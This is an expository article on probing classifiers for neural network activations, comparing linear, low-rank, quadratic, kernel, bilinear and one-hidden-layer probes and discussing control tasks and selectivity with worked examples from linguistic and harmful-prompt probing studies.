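# Probes between linear and deep: low-rank, quadratic, kernel, bilinear and one-hidden-layer probes

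## What a linear probe can read, and what richer probes add

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from the internal state of a neural network, while the network stays fixed. The property may be a word's part of speech, the grammatical link between two words, or whether a user's prompt is harmful. If a probe predicts the property well on new inputs, then a function of the probe's type can recover it from that state. The most common type is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. The most powerful probes are deep networks. Low-rank, quadratic, kernel and bilinear probes, and probes with one hidden layer, fall between the two.

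### Activations and frozen networks

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. Each layer holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The length of this vector is d, which is 4096 in many language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. No operation singles out the individual coordinates of that sum, so a feature may lie along any direction in the d-dimensional space, and a probe has to combine many coordinates to find it.

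Some properties belong to a whole text rather than a single token. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) train probes to flag harmful prompts, averaging the activations of all tokens in a prompt before applying the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead defines its linear probe as scoring each token and then averaging the scores. The order makes no difference for a linear probe, because the weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums, but it generally matters for a nonlinear one. For example, if a coordinate is +1 at one token and −1 at the next, squaring its average gives 0, while averaging its squares gives 1. A fair comparison between a linear and a nonlinear probe therefore has to use the same pooling method for both.

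The network is frozen while the probe trains, so only the probe's parameters change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced linear probes as a general tool for studying image classifiers, does this by blocking the probe's gradients from flowing into the network. Otherwise, training could change the activations to suit the probe, and the probe's accuracy would describe the altered network rather than the original.

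Researchers fit a probe on a training set of labelled examples, choose settings such as the number of hidden units on a validation set, and report performance on a test set used in neither step. Oldfield and colleagues, for instance, use WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, with about 86,800 training and 1,700 test examples, and hold back a fifth of the training examples for validation. The separate test set matters more for larger probes, because a probe with more parameters than training examples can often fit the training labels perfectly even when those labels are random. Alain and Bengio warn that probe measurements become meaningless in that situation.

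### The linear probe as logistic regression

For a yes-or-no property, the linear probe is ordinary logistic regression. Given an activation h, it computes the score

s = wᵀh + c = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + c,

where the weights w and the constant c are the parameters. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training chooses w and c to minimize the cross-entropy over N training examples with labels yᵢ equal to 1 or 0:

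L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

The loss is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels, and it grows without limit as the probability assigned to a correct label approaches zero. For more than two classes, the weights form a matrix W with one row per class, and softmax turns the vector Wh + c into probabilities that sum to one.

Only the component of h along w affects the score, so the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a straight line. Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so a bad result cannot be due to training getting stuck in a poor local minimum. A quadratic probe with a full set of coefficients keeps this guarantee because its score is linear in those coefficients. Probes with a hidden layer or a factored weight matrix do not have it.

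Raw accuracy is misleading when one class is rare, so papers often report other measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive examples that the probe labels correctly and the share of negative examples that it labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe flags). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5.

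### A task that defeats every linear probe

Suppose an activation h = a·p + b·q + m carries two binary features, a and b, each +1 or −1, where p, q and m are fixed vectors and p and q are not parallel. For example, a could record whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and b whether its verb is, so that a = b means the two agree. One linear probe can read a from h and another can read b, but no linear probe can read whether a and b are equal.

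We can see why by substituting h into the formula for the score, which gives s = ua + vb + t, where u = wᵀp, v = wᵀq and t = wᵀm + c. There are four cases to check.

| a | b | Equal? | Score of any linear probe | Score of one example, a − b + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | u + v + t | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −u − v + t | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | u − v + t | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −u + v + t | −1 |

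A perfect probe needs positive scores in the first two rows and negative scores in the last two. Each pair of scores adds up to 2t, so t would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible for any choice of weights.

The example in the last column shows how much the metrics can differ on such a task. It classifies three of the four equally frequent cases correctly. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 75% and its F1 is 0.8, which might be mistaken for partial success. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because one of the two negative cases scores higher than both positives and the other scores lower than both. Every linear probe has this AUROC here because the two positive scores lie at equal distances on either side of t, as do the two negative scores, so the positive case scores higher in exactly half of the positive-negative pairs.

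The proof depends on how the network stores the two features. If an earlier layer has already compared them and written the product ab along a third direction, a linear probe can read equality from that direction. A linear probe for equality can therefore fail even when a and b are each linearly readable, because the network has not stored their comparison linearly.

### The families and their sizes

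The table below lists the main families of probes. h is a single activation, while x and y are two activations, usually from two tokens in the same sentence. The function g is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel k(·,·) is a similarity function that equals an inner product in some feature space, possibly an infinite-dimensional one.

| Family | Score | Input vectors | What the family adds to a linear probe | Parameters at d = 4096 |
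|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | wᵀh + c | 1 | – | 4,097 |
| Low-rank linear, several classes | L(Rh) + c | 1 | A restriction: all class scores depend on the same few directions | 41,455 for 45 classes and 10 directions (184,365 without the restriction) |
| Full quadratic | hᵀQh + wᵀh + c | 1 | Products of every pair of coordinates | 8,394,753 |
| Low-rank quadratic | hᵀAᵀAh | 1 | Squares of the activation's components along learned directions | 262,144 for 64 directions |
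| Kernel regression | Σᵢ αᵢ k(hᵢ, h) | 1 | Nonlinear similarity to the training examples hᵢ | One coefficient per training example |
| One hidden layer | vᵀg(Uh + e) + c | 1 | Learned nonlinear features | 262,273 for 64 units |
| Full bilinear | xᵀWy | 2 | Products of a coordinate of x with a coordinate of y | 16,777,216 |
| Structural | ‖Bx − By‖ | 2 | A distance between tokens after a learned linear map | 262,144 for 64 directions |
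| Kernelized structural | Distance computed from k(Bx, By) | 2 | A nonlinear distance with the same matrix B | 262,144 for 64 directions |

A polynomial of degree at most ℓ in n variables has "n + ℓ choose ℓ" coefficients (Lee and Kondor, 2026, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*). For a quadratic probe with n = 4096 and ℓ = 2, this gives 4,098 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,394,753 coefficients, of which 8,390,656 are for squares and pairwise products, 4,096 are for linear terms and one is the constant. Trained on a collection the size of WildGuardMix, such a probe would have about 97 coefficients per training prompt. Lee and Kondor avoid needing so many coefficients by building the quadratic part from a small number of learned directions, as do Oldfield and colleagues.

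For an activation of length 4,096, a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units needs 64 × 4,096 input weights, 64 offsets, 64 output weights and one constant. The same probe needs fewer input weights when the activation is shorter. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026), which probes vectors of length 512 from an audio model, lists 513 parameters for its linear probe and about 32,900 for its 64-unit probe.

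Parameter count is only a rough guide to what a probe can express. Three probes in the table have 262,144 parameters and a fourth has 129 more, yet the four compute quite different functions. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) replace a linear distance with a kernel-based one, which makes the probe more expressive without adding parameters. They acknowledge that complexity stays constant only if parameter count is a good proxy for it.

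Names vary between papers. Oldfield and colleagues call the low-rank quadratic probe "bilinear", although it takes a single activation h and is not linear in it, since doubling h multiplies the score by four. A bilinear probe in the strict sense takes two activations, x and y, and doubling x while y stays fixed doubles the score. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use a strictly bilinear probe to predict which word in a sentence is the grammatical parent of another. They call the one-hidden-layer probe MLP-1, where MLP stands for multilayer perceptron.

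### Why the choice of family is contested

Several of these families can solve the equality task. The quadratic probe does so most directly, because the product ab is +1 exactly when a and b are equal. A deep classifier could solve it too, but deep classifiers are usually avoided as probes because they can also solve much harder tasks. Hewitt and Liang argue that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training examples can learn any task from it. For example, a deep probe could reconstruct the sentence from the activations and then parse it. Its high accuracy would show that the probe had learned to parse, which it could equally have done from the raw text.

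Alain and Bengio invoke the data processing inequality, by which no layer can carry more information about the label than the layer it was computed from, so the raw input carries at least as much as any activation. They compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person deciding whether to run can use only the picture. A network puts information into a more usable form, and a probe can detect that change only if some forms are too hard for the probe to use.

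Researchers still follow this reasoning. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes to look for directions and angles in language and vision-language models, because a nonlinear probe might solve the task on its own. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in a representation from one that is merely computable from it, and recommend simple probes unless extra complexity is justified. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks provide a partial check by using random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing them.

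The opposite worry is that a linear probe misses information the network stores in another form. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, documents that researchers have often taken low probe accuracy to mean that a property is absent or unusable. The equality task shows that this inference is wrong. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, supports the preference for linear probes. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers only some, and report substantial evidence against the strong version. White and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a language model to encode its knowledge in a form that a linear probe can read.

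Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that one should use the most complex probe available, because the aim is to estimate how much information the activations carry about the property. The argument is sound for that aim. With unlimited data, no probe's cross-entropy can fall below the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activation is known, so the best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate. But this estimate reveals little about the network, because by the data processing inequality its activations can't carry more information about the property than its input does.

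Intermediate families are a compromise between these positions. Lee and Kondor defend bounded probes by arguing that a family with finitely many degrees of freedom cannot represent arbitrary decision boundaries. The bound also makes a success easier to describe. If a quadratic probe succeeds where a linear one fails, getting from the activation to the answer took at most a weighted sum of pairwise products, whereas a deep probe's success leaves that step unspecified. In the equality task, the step is a single multiplication. The probe's accuracy cannot establish whether the network represents agreement or only the two features that the probe multiplied.

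A richer probe's higher score does not by itself show that the representation is nonlinear. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* uses the gap between its 64-unit probe and its linear probe to measure how nonlinear the encoding is. This is valid only if the gap comes from the representation. The larger probe may also score higher because it can fit regularities in the dataset that the network never organized. Training two probes with different losses can also make one score higher, even when the activations suit both equally well.

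## Limiting a probe by rank or width

One way to find out how much of a probe's score comes from its own capacity is to shrink the probe and record how much the score drops. Lowering the rank of the weight matrix shrinks a linear probe with several classes, and using fewer hidden units shrinks a probe with a hidden layer.

### Factoring the weight matrix

A linear probe for k classes multiplies the activation h by a k × d matrix A and adds a constant for each class. To limit the rank of A to ℓ, Hewitt and Liang write A as a product LR, where L is k × ℓ and R is ℓ × d, and train L and R instead of A. The probe first computes z = Rh, which contains ℓ weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, and then Lz, so every class score is a weighted sum of the same ℓ numbers. With 45 part-of-speech tags and ℓ = 10, the probe scores all 45 tags from ten numbers, so two activations that share those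 ten numbers get identical scores even if they differ otherwise.

Training determines only the space that the rows of R span. The individual rows have no meaning of their own, because replacing L with LM and R with M⁻¹R, for any invertible ℓ × ℓ matrix M, leaves the product LR unchanged.

A rank limit can only reduce what a linear probe can compute. Every product LR is itself a k × d matrix, so an unrestricted linear probe can compute anything that a low-rank one can. The low-rank probe may do better on new data if the unrestricted one has overfitted, but its scores are still linear in h, so it cannot solve the equality task at any rank.

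For a yes-or-no property, A has a single row, wᵀ, so its rank is already one. A softmax probe with two classes has two rows, but subtracting the same vector from both leaves the probabilities unchanged, and subtracting the second row from both leaves one nonzero row. Likewise, at most k − 1 directions affect the probabilities for k classes, so a rank limit of 45 does not restrict a probe for 45 tags.

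Below that, the probe can still name many classes, but it tolerates less noise. Suppose that R maps the typical activations of 45 classes to points 8 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, and that each row of L is a unit vector pointing at a different one. Two dimensions are then enough to give every class the highest score at its own point, but the correct class leads its neighbours by only 1 − cos 8°, or about 0.01. If each class had its own perpendicular direction, the lead would be 1.

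A rank limit also matters for the d × d matrices in quadratic and bilinear probes, which can otherwise have rank up to d. If W = UᵀV, the bilinear score xᵀWy is the inner product of Ux and Vy, so a probe with a rank limit of 50 reduces each token to 50 numbers before comparing the two tokens.

A yes-or-no linear probe already reads only one direction in the activations, so researchers have to restrict its input instead of its rank. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect concepts such as ambition in short texts. They first compress the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which activations vary most. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the probe reaches 91% accuracy with all 4,096 dimensions, 80% with 80 and 74% with 20. They take the accuracy that remains after compression as evidence that the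 activations hold the concept. PCA only restricts where the probe's direction can point, so the eleven-point loss at 80 dimensions shows that part of the useful direction lies outside the 80 directions of greatest variance, not that the concept needs a more complex probe.

### A hard limit and a trace-norm penalty

Factoring A sets a hard limit on the number of directions. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, compare it with a penalty on the trace norm, also known as the nuclear norm. Both depend on the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of A, which measure how strongly the matrix responds to each of a set of perpendicular directions in activation space. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the trace norm is their sum. The penalized probe minimizes

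cross-entropy + λ(σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

where a larger λ favours a simpler matrix over a closer fit.

A rank limit and a trace-norm penalty can both drop a matrix's weakest directions, but the penalty also shrinks the directions it keeps. For a matrix with singular values 5, 1 and 0.1, the closest matrix of rank two has singular values 5, 1 and 0. Approximating the same matrix with half the squared error as the loss and a trace-norm penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from each singular value, stopping at zero, which gives 4.5, 0.5 and 0. Halving A halves its trace norm but leaves its rank unchanged, so the penalty makes a probe less confident as well as simpler. In a yes-or-no probe, the only singular value is the length of w, so the penalty only discourages long weight vectors.

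Pimentel and colleagues describe the hard limit as a control on capacity, the set of functions the probe can represent, and the penalty as a bias in training that leaves this set unchanged. The penalty keeps the training problem convex, which the factorization does not, and it offers finer control when there are few classes, because the number of classes caps the rank. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents a software toolkit for probing, prefers the trace norm for the second reason. If ℓ is large enough, the trace norm of A equals the minimum, over all factorizations A = LR, of half the sum of the squared entries of L and R. Ordinary weight decay on L and R, which penalizes their squared entries, therefore acts as a trace-norm penalty on A.

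Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 linear probes with each method for every combination of language, representation and task, and the two methods showed similar trends. Under the tightest constraints, part-of-speech probes did best on one-hot vectors, which encode only a word's identity, and worse on activations from the language model BERT. A heavily constrained probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which one-hot vectors supply directly. A probe's simplicity alone is therefore no better than its accuracy alone for judging a representation.

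### Width as the matching control

A probe with one hidden layer of ℓ units computes W₂g(W₁h), where W₁ has ℓ rows and g is the ReLU function. Without g, this is the factored linear probe, with W₂ as L and W₁ as R. A probe with ten hidden units and a linear probe of rank ten therefore use the same number of directions and weights, so a difference between their scores comes from the ReLU or from training. If the hidden layer were wider than the linear probe's rank, the number of directions would differ too.

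Hewitt and Liang point out that one could instead keep many hidden units and limit the rank of W₁, so that the probe would compute many nonlinear features from a few directions. They vary the width because an experimenter has to choose a width anyway.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Smaller probes usually lose some accuracy, so a researcher needs a way to tell whether the lost accuracy reflected the representation or the probe. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this purpose. A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but each word type (distinct word form) gets a random label that stays the same for every occurrence. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

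They built control tasks for two linguistic tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word. For the control version, they drew a random tag for each word type, matching the frequencies of the real tags, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. In dependency edge prediction, the probe picks out each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. For the control version, they assigned each word type one of three rules with equal probability: its parent is always itself, always the first word, or always the last word.

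A probe can do well on the tagging control only by identifying each word from its activation and memorizing its label, so it can do no better than chance on words absent from the training data. The parent control also requires the probe to identify which candidate is first, last or the word itself. Because this control assigns only three rules, it can be easier than real parsing, and some probes have negative selectivity on it. Selectivity can therefore be compared between probes on the same task but not between the two tasks.

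### What Hewitt and Liang found in ELMo

Hewitt and Liang mainly probed the first of the two recurrent layers in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of grammatically annotated English text. They reduced the rank or width from a nominal 1,000 to 2, 4, 10 and 45 for tagging and to 5, 10, 50 and 100 for predicting parents. They also varied weight decay, the number of training sentences, the number of training steps and dropout, which randomly sets some inputs or hidden units to zero during training. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent on the development set.

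| Setting | Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Tags: selectivity | Parents: real | Parents: control | Parents: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear (tags) or bilinear (parents) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout 0.4 | Linear or bilinear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
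| Dropout 0.4 | One hidden layer | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dropout 0.4 | Two hidden layers | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Tuned | Linear or bilinear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Tuned | One hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Tuned | Two hidden layers | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

For tagging, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so almost all the extra capacity is capacity to memorize. Limiting the linear probe to rank ten lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 points on the control task, so ten directions hold nearly all the tag information that a linear probe can extract from this layer.

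The paper is inconsistent about the size of the tuned tagging networks, which have ten hidden units in the table's caption but 45 in the text. If the caption is right, the matching linear probe has rank ten, and adding the ReLU in the one-hidden-layer network raises real accuracy by 0.2 points and control accuracy by 16.6. If the text is right, the matching linear probe is the unrestricted one, and the ReLU adds nothing to real accuracy and 9.4 points to control accuracy. Either way, the nonlinearity helps with memorization far more than with tagging.

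The probes also made different mistakes. The network was better at telling adjectives from nouns inside noun phrases, but it often labelled singular proper nouns that end in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detects "proper noun" and "looks plural" separately and combines the two features itself, which the linear probe is less able to do.

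For the parent results, the text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe without regularization, but the table lists 6.6 for that default setting and 16.7 for dropout. A second table, which compares layers at default settings, lists 6.7 for the same probe, so 6.6 is almost certainly right. The text also says the parent probe with two hidden layers was tuned by weight decay of 0.1, while the caption says it was tuned by a limit of 50. Finally, the text claims that the tuned settings are considerably more selective than dropout in every case, but the tuned bilinear probe has less than half the selectivity of the one with dropout.

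### Whether syntax is out of a bilinear probe's reach

Hewitt and Liang conclude from the parent task that some information about syntactic trees is "not available to a bilinear function". A network with one hidden layer beats the bilinear probe by more than three points with default settings and with dropout, which seems to support them, but this advantage disappears after tuning. The tuned bilinear probe scores 91.0, compared with 90.5 for one hidden layer and 92.8 for two. The bilinear probe's half-point lead is too small to count, because its accuracy under the same default settings is 89.0 in one of the paper's tables and 89.7 in the other.

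Regularization alone raised the bilinear probe's score from 89.0 to 91.0. Regularization cannot make a probe more expressive, so part of the gap between the bilinear probe and the networks under default settings came from training, not from the limits of bilinear functions. The networks that beat the bilinear probe most clearly, those with dropout, also score above 93% on the control task, so it is hard to attribute their lead to the representation.

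The bilinear probe's formula puts it at a further disadvantage. Its score for candidate parent j of word i is hⱼᵀAhᵢ + b, where b is the same for all candidates and so cancels in the softmax. The score has no term uᵀhⱼ that depends on the candidate alone. Such a term could give higher scores to words that are likely parents of almost anything, such as verbs, than to unlikely parents, such as determiners. The hidden-layer probes receive both activations and can learn to score candidates this way. The bilinear probe can approximate the missing term only if some vector c satisfies cᵀhᵢ ≈ 1 for every word, in which case setting A = ucᵀ gives approximately uᵀhⱼ.

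The study shows that this bilinear probe, as trained, was less accurate than a network with two hidden layers. The stronger claim about bilinear functions would need a comparison with a probe that includes the missing term.

### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best model for such a task memorizes a label for each word and guesses the most frequent label for unseen words. Selectivity therefore shows how well a probe can memorize words, but little about how well it could learn a task that depends on context.

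*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) argues that control tasks can rank probes wrongly. The paper compares three ways of reading part-of-speech tags from the language model GPT-2: logistic regression, a network with 512 hidden units per layer, and a learned prefix that makes GPT-2 output the tag. When GPT-2's weights were replaced with random ones, the prefix method scored 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag. Logistic regression still scored 38.8% and the network 47.9%. By this test, the prefix learns the least on its own. Yet on the trained model, the prefix had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the network and 40.8 for logistic regression.

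Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to the assumption that success on a control task depends only on the probe. When GPT-2's weights were random, control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for the network probe and from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prefix probe. Control accuracy therefore also depends on the representation, because a probe has to recognize a word before it can recall its random label.

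An earlier defence of control tasks, by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, does not resolve this. They derive that the gap in cross-entropy between the control task and the real task estimates, up to an error term, how much information a representation carries about the real labels. The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the representation, but each word determines its control label, and activations usually identify the word. They also compared selectivity with an alternative criterion that randomizes the representations instead of the labels, using more than 10,000 probe settings. They report high agreement, but the rank correlations lie between 0.09 and 0.16.

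A better reply is to use selectivity more narrowly, to help compare probes on the same activations. The reversal that Li and colleagues found concerns the prefix, which changes GPT-2's computation and so is not a probe on frozen activations. Their two ordinary probes rank in the same order on both tests, although this comparison is confounded by a difference in inputs, since logistic regression read only the last layer and the network read a mixture of layers. Selectivity also depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang's default linear tagging probe has a control accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, and they attribute the difference to how easily the word can be identified from each layer. A difference in selectivity between layers or models therefore mixes the property of interest with the ease of recognizing words.

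Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid having to choose a width. They measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has similar accuracies on real tags (97.5%) and random control tags (91.9%), but transmitting the real tags takes about 85 kilobits, while transmitting the control tags takes about 470.

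### Rank and width in later models

Pimentel and colleagues extended the width comparison to BERT and two of its successors, training networks with up to five hidden layers and between 32 and 1,024 units. They measured each network's capacity by its training accuracy on labels shuffled token by token, so that even the same word could have different labels. Low-capacity networks did as well as high-capacity ones at tagging and at naming the relation between two given words, but accuracy on full dependency parsing rose with capacity. They regard the first two tasks as too easy to reveal much, and looking words up in a dictionary built from the training data gets 86% of English tags right. The tiny gain from hidden units in Hewitt and Liang's tagging results may be due as much to the task as to ELMo.

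*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied control tasks to 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, using linear probes and networks with 64 hidden units. For inflection, such as tense or number, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. For the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", selectivity was close to zero, largely because the word itself almost completely determines its base form, so a probe can do well on both the real task and the control by memorizing words. On this task, the network was less selective than the linear probe, although slightly more accurate at most depths. Because the study used only one width, it cannot separate the effect of the ReLU from that of the number of units.

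*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to tasks without word-level labels. It reports selectivity as a difference in AUROC for probes on 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Researchers have also begun to test whether the network uses the directions that a probe reads. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removes the strongest singular directions of a trained linear probe from the activations and measures how much worse the model performs. On Parity, where the model tracks whether a count is odd or even, removing one direction has the full effect, as expected, because a linear probe for two classes uses only one direction. On a task with nested brackets, some early layers require removing more directions. In the same study, a probe with a hidden layer of 256 units was only negligibly better than the linear probe at the layers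 that mattered.

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained probes of rank two to five to recover distances between the nodes of a tree while Qwen models found paths through it. They first reduced the activations to ten principal components. Keeping more components made the probes more accurate, but removing the directions those probes found harmed the model's performance less. The extra components had let the probes use information that mattered less to the model's own solution.

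## Quadratic probes on a single activation

Where rank and width limits make a probe smaller, a quadratic probe extends the linear one with products of pairs of coordinates. Its score is

s = hᵀQh + wᵀh + c,

where Q is a d × d matrix and hᵀQh is the sum of Qᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ over all i and j, including the squares with i = j. Setting Q to zero gives back the linear probe.

### Reading the matrix through its eigenvectors

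Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ multiply the same product hᵢhⱼ, so only their sum affects the score. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) proves this for bilinear layers, which multiply two linear maps of the same input. In the proof, Q is the sum of a symmetric part (Q + Qᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2. Because hᵀAh is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so hᵀAh = hᵀAᵀh = −hᵀAh, and hᵀAh must be zero. We can therefore assume Q is symmetric, which nearly halves the number of coefficients.

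A symmetric matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length one, with real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. In terms of these,

hᵀQh = λ₁(v₁ᵀh)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀh)² + … + λ_d(v_dᵀh)².

Each term depends on the size of the activation's projection onto one direction, regardless of sign. A large projection counts towards "yes" if the eigenvalue is positive and towards "no" if it is negative. If t = vᵀh and the linear part of the score contributes βt, then λt² + βt = λ(t + β/(2λ))² − β²/(4λ), so the probe measures distance from t = −β/(2λ) instead of from zero.

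Pearce and colleagues used this decomposition to work out what a small image classifier had learned. It was trained to label a handwritten digit "true" if it resembled a certain target image or its negative, and "false" otherwise. The classifier's matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was enough to do the task. The projection onto this eigenvector is large and positive for images like the target and large and negative for images like its negative, so squaring it makes both count as "true". In ordinary digit classifiers, they could also see overfitting, because the eigenvectors put weight on isolated outlying pixels unless training had added noise to the images. A language model's activations can't be viewed as images in this way, so the eigenvectors of a probe on them are harder to interpret.

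### Equality, area and rings

In the equality task, the activation is h = a·p + b·q + m, where a and b are each +1 or −1. Since p and q are not parallel, there is a vector v with vᵀp = vᵀq = 1, and vᵀ(h − m) equals a + b. The score (a + b)² − 2 is then +2 when a and b are equal and −2 when they differ, so a single squared direction is enough to solve the task. In Lee and Kondor's test on synthetic activations of length 64, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and a full quadratic probe had 1.000.

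The quadratic probe may need its linear part to do this. Suppose that m = p. When a = −1, the activation is q if b = +1 and −q if b = −1. These two cases need opposite answers, but hᵀQh is the same for q and −q for any Q. The linear part can tell them apart. Subtracting the average activation first also works if all four combinations of a and b are equally frequent.

One squared direction is enough only because a² and b² are always 1. The product of two continuous features needs two squared directions with opposite signs, since ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². Lee and Kondor tested such a product with synthetic activations that encoded a width and a height, each between 0 and 1, and used probes to predict the area. The full quadratic probe explained all of the variance, and the linear probe explained 85%. This is close to the 6/7, or about 86%, that the best linear formula explains when the sides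 are independent and uniformly distributed. A target can therefore be a product even when a linear probe scores high.

A class that lies inside a ring also needs two squared directions. Let x and y be an activation's coordinates in the plane of the ring, measured from its centre, and let r be the ring's radius. The score r² − x² − y² is positive inside the ring and negative outside. A linear probe fails because its score at the centre is the average of its scores at two opposite points outside, so it can't be positive at the centre and negative at both points. A single squared direction also fails, even with a linear term, because any region where its score is positive extends infinitely far.

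### Classes that differ in spread

Quadratic scores also arise from a standard statistical model. Suppose that the activations of the "yes" class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and those of the "no" class follow one with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities gives the best possible score, which is a quadratic probe with

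Q = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹) and w = Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀.

The constant c contains the terms that do not depend on h, including the relative frequency of the classes. If the two covariance matrices are equal, Q is zero and a linear probe is optimal. A quadratic probe helps when the classes differ in spread or in how their coordinates vary together.

For example, suppose the activation h along a single direction has mean zero in both classes, with variance 4 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and the classes are equally common. The best score is 0.375h² − 0.693, so the quadratic probe predicts "yes" when |h| exceeds about 1.36. A linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 in this case.

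A difference in spread may be unrelated to the property of interest. If token activations varied independently around a common mean, their average over 100 tokens would have a tenth of the variance of their average over 10. A quadratic probe on averaged activations could then distinguish long prompts from short ones, and it would appear to detect harm in any collection where harmful prompts tend to be longer. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts of similar length would show whether the probe relies on length.

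### Low-rank terms of any degree

To avoid the millions of coefficients in a full matrix Q, Oldfield and colleagues use a weighted sum of R squared projections, and they build terms of higher degree k in the same way:

λ₁(u₁ᵀh)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂ᵀh)ᵏ + … + λ_R(u_Rᵀh)ᵏ.

Each degree has its own weights λ and directions u. R is the CP rank, named after the canonical polyadic decomposition of tensors. On Gemma 3 27B, where d is 5,376, a CP rank of 64 needs 344,128 parameters for each degree above one. An unrestricted polynomial of degree five would need about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ parameters.

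Lee and Kondor also limit the CP rank, but each of their quadratic terms is the product of two different linear scores. One such term can represent the product of two continuous features, while Oldfield and colleagues' form needs two squares to do this. The same CP rank therefore allows different functions in the two papers.

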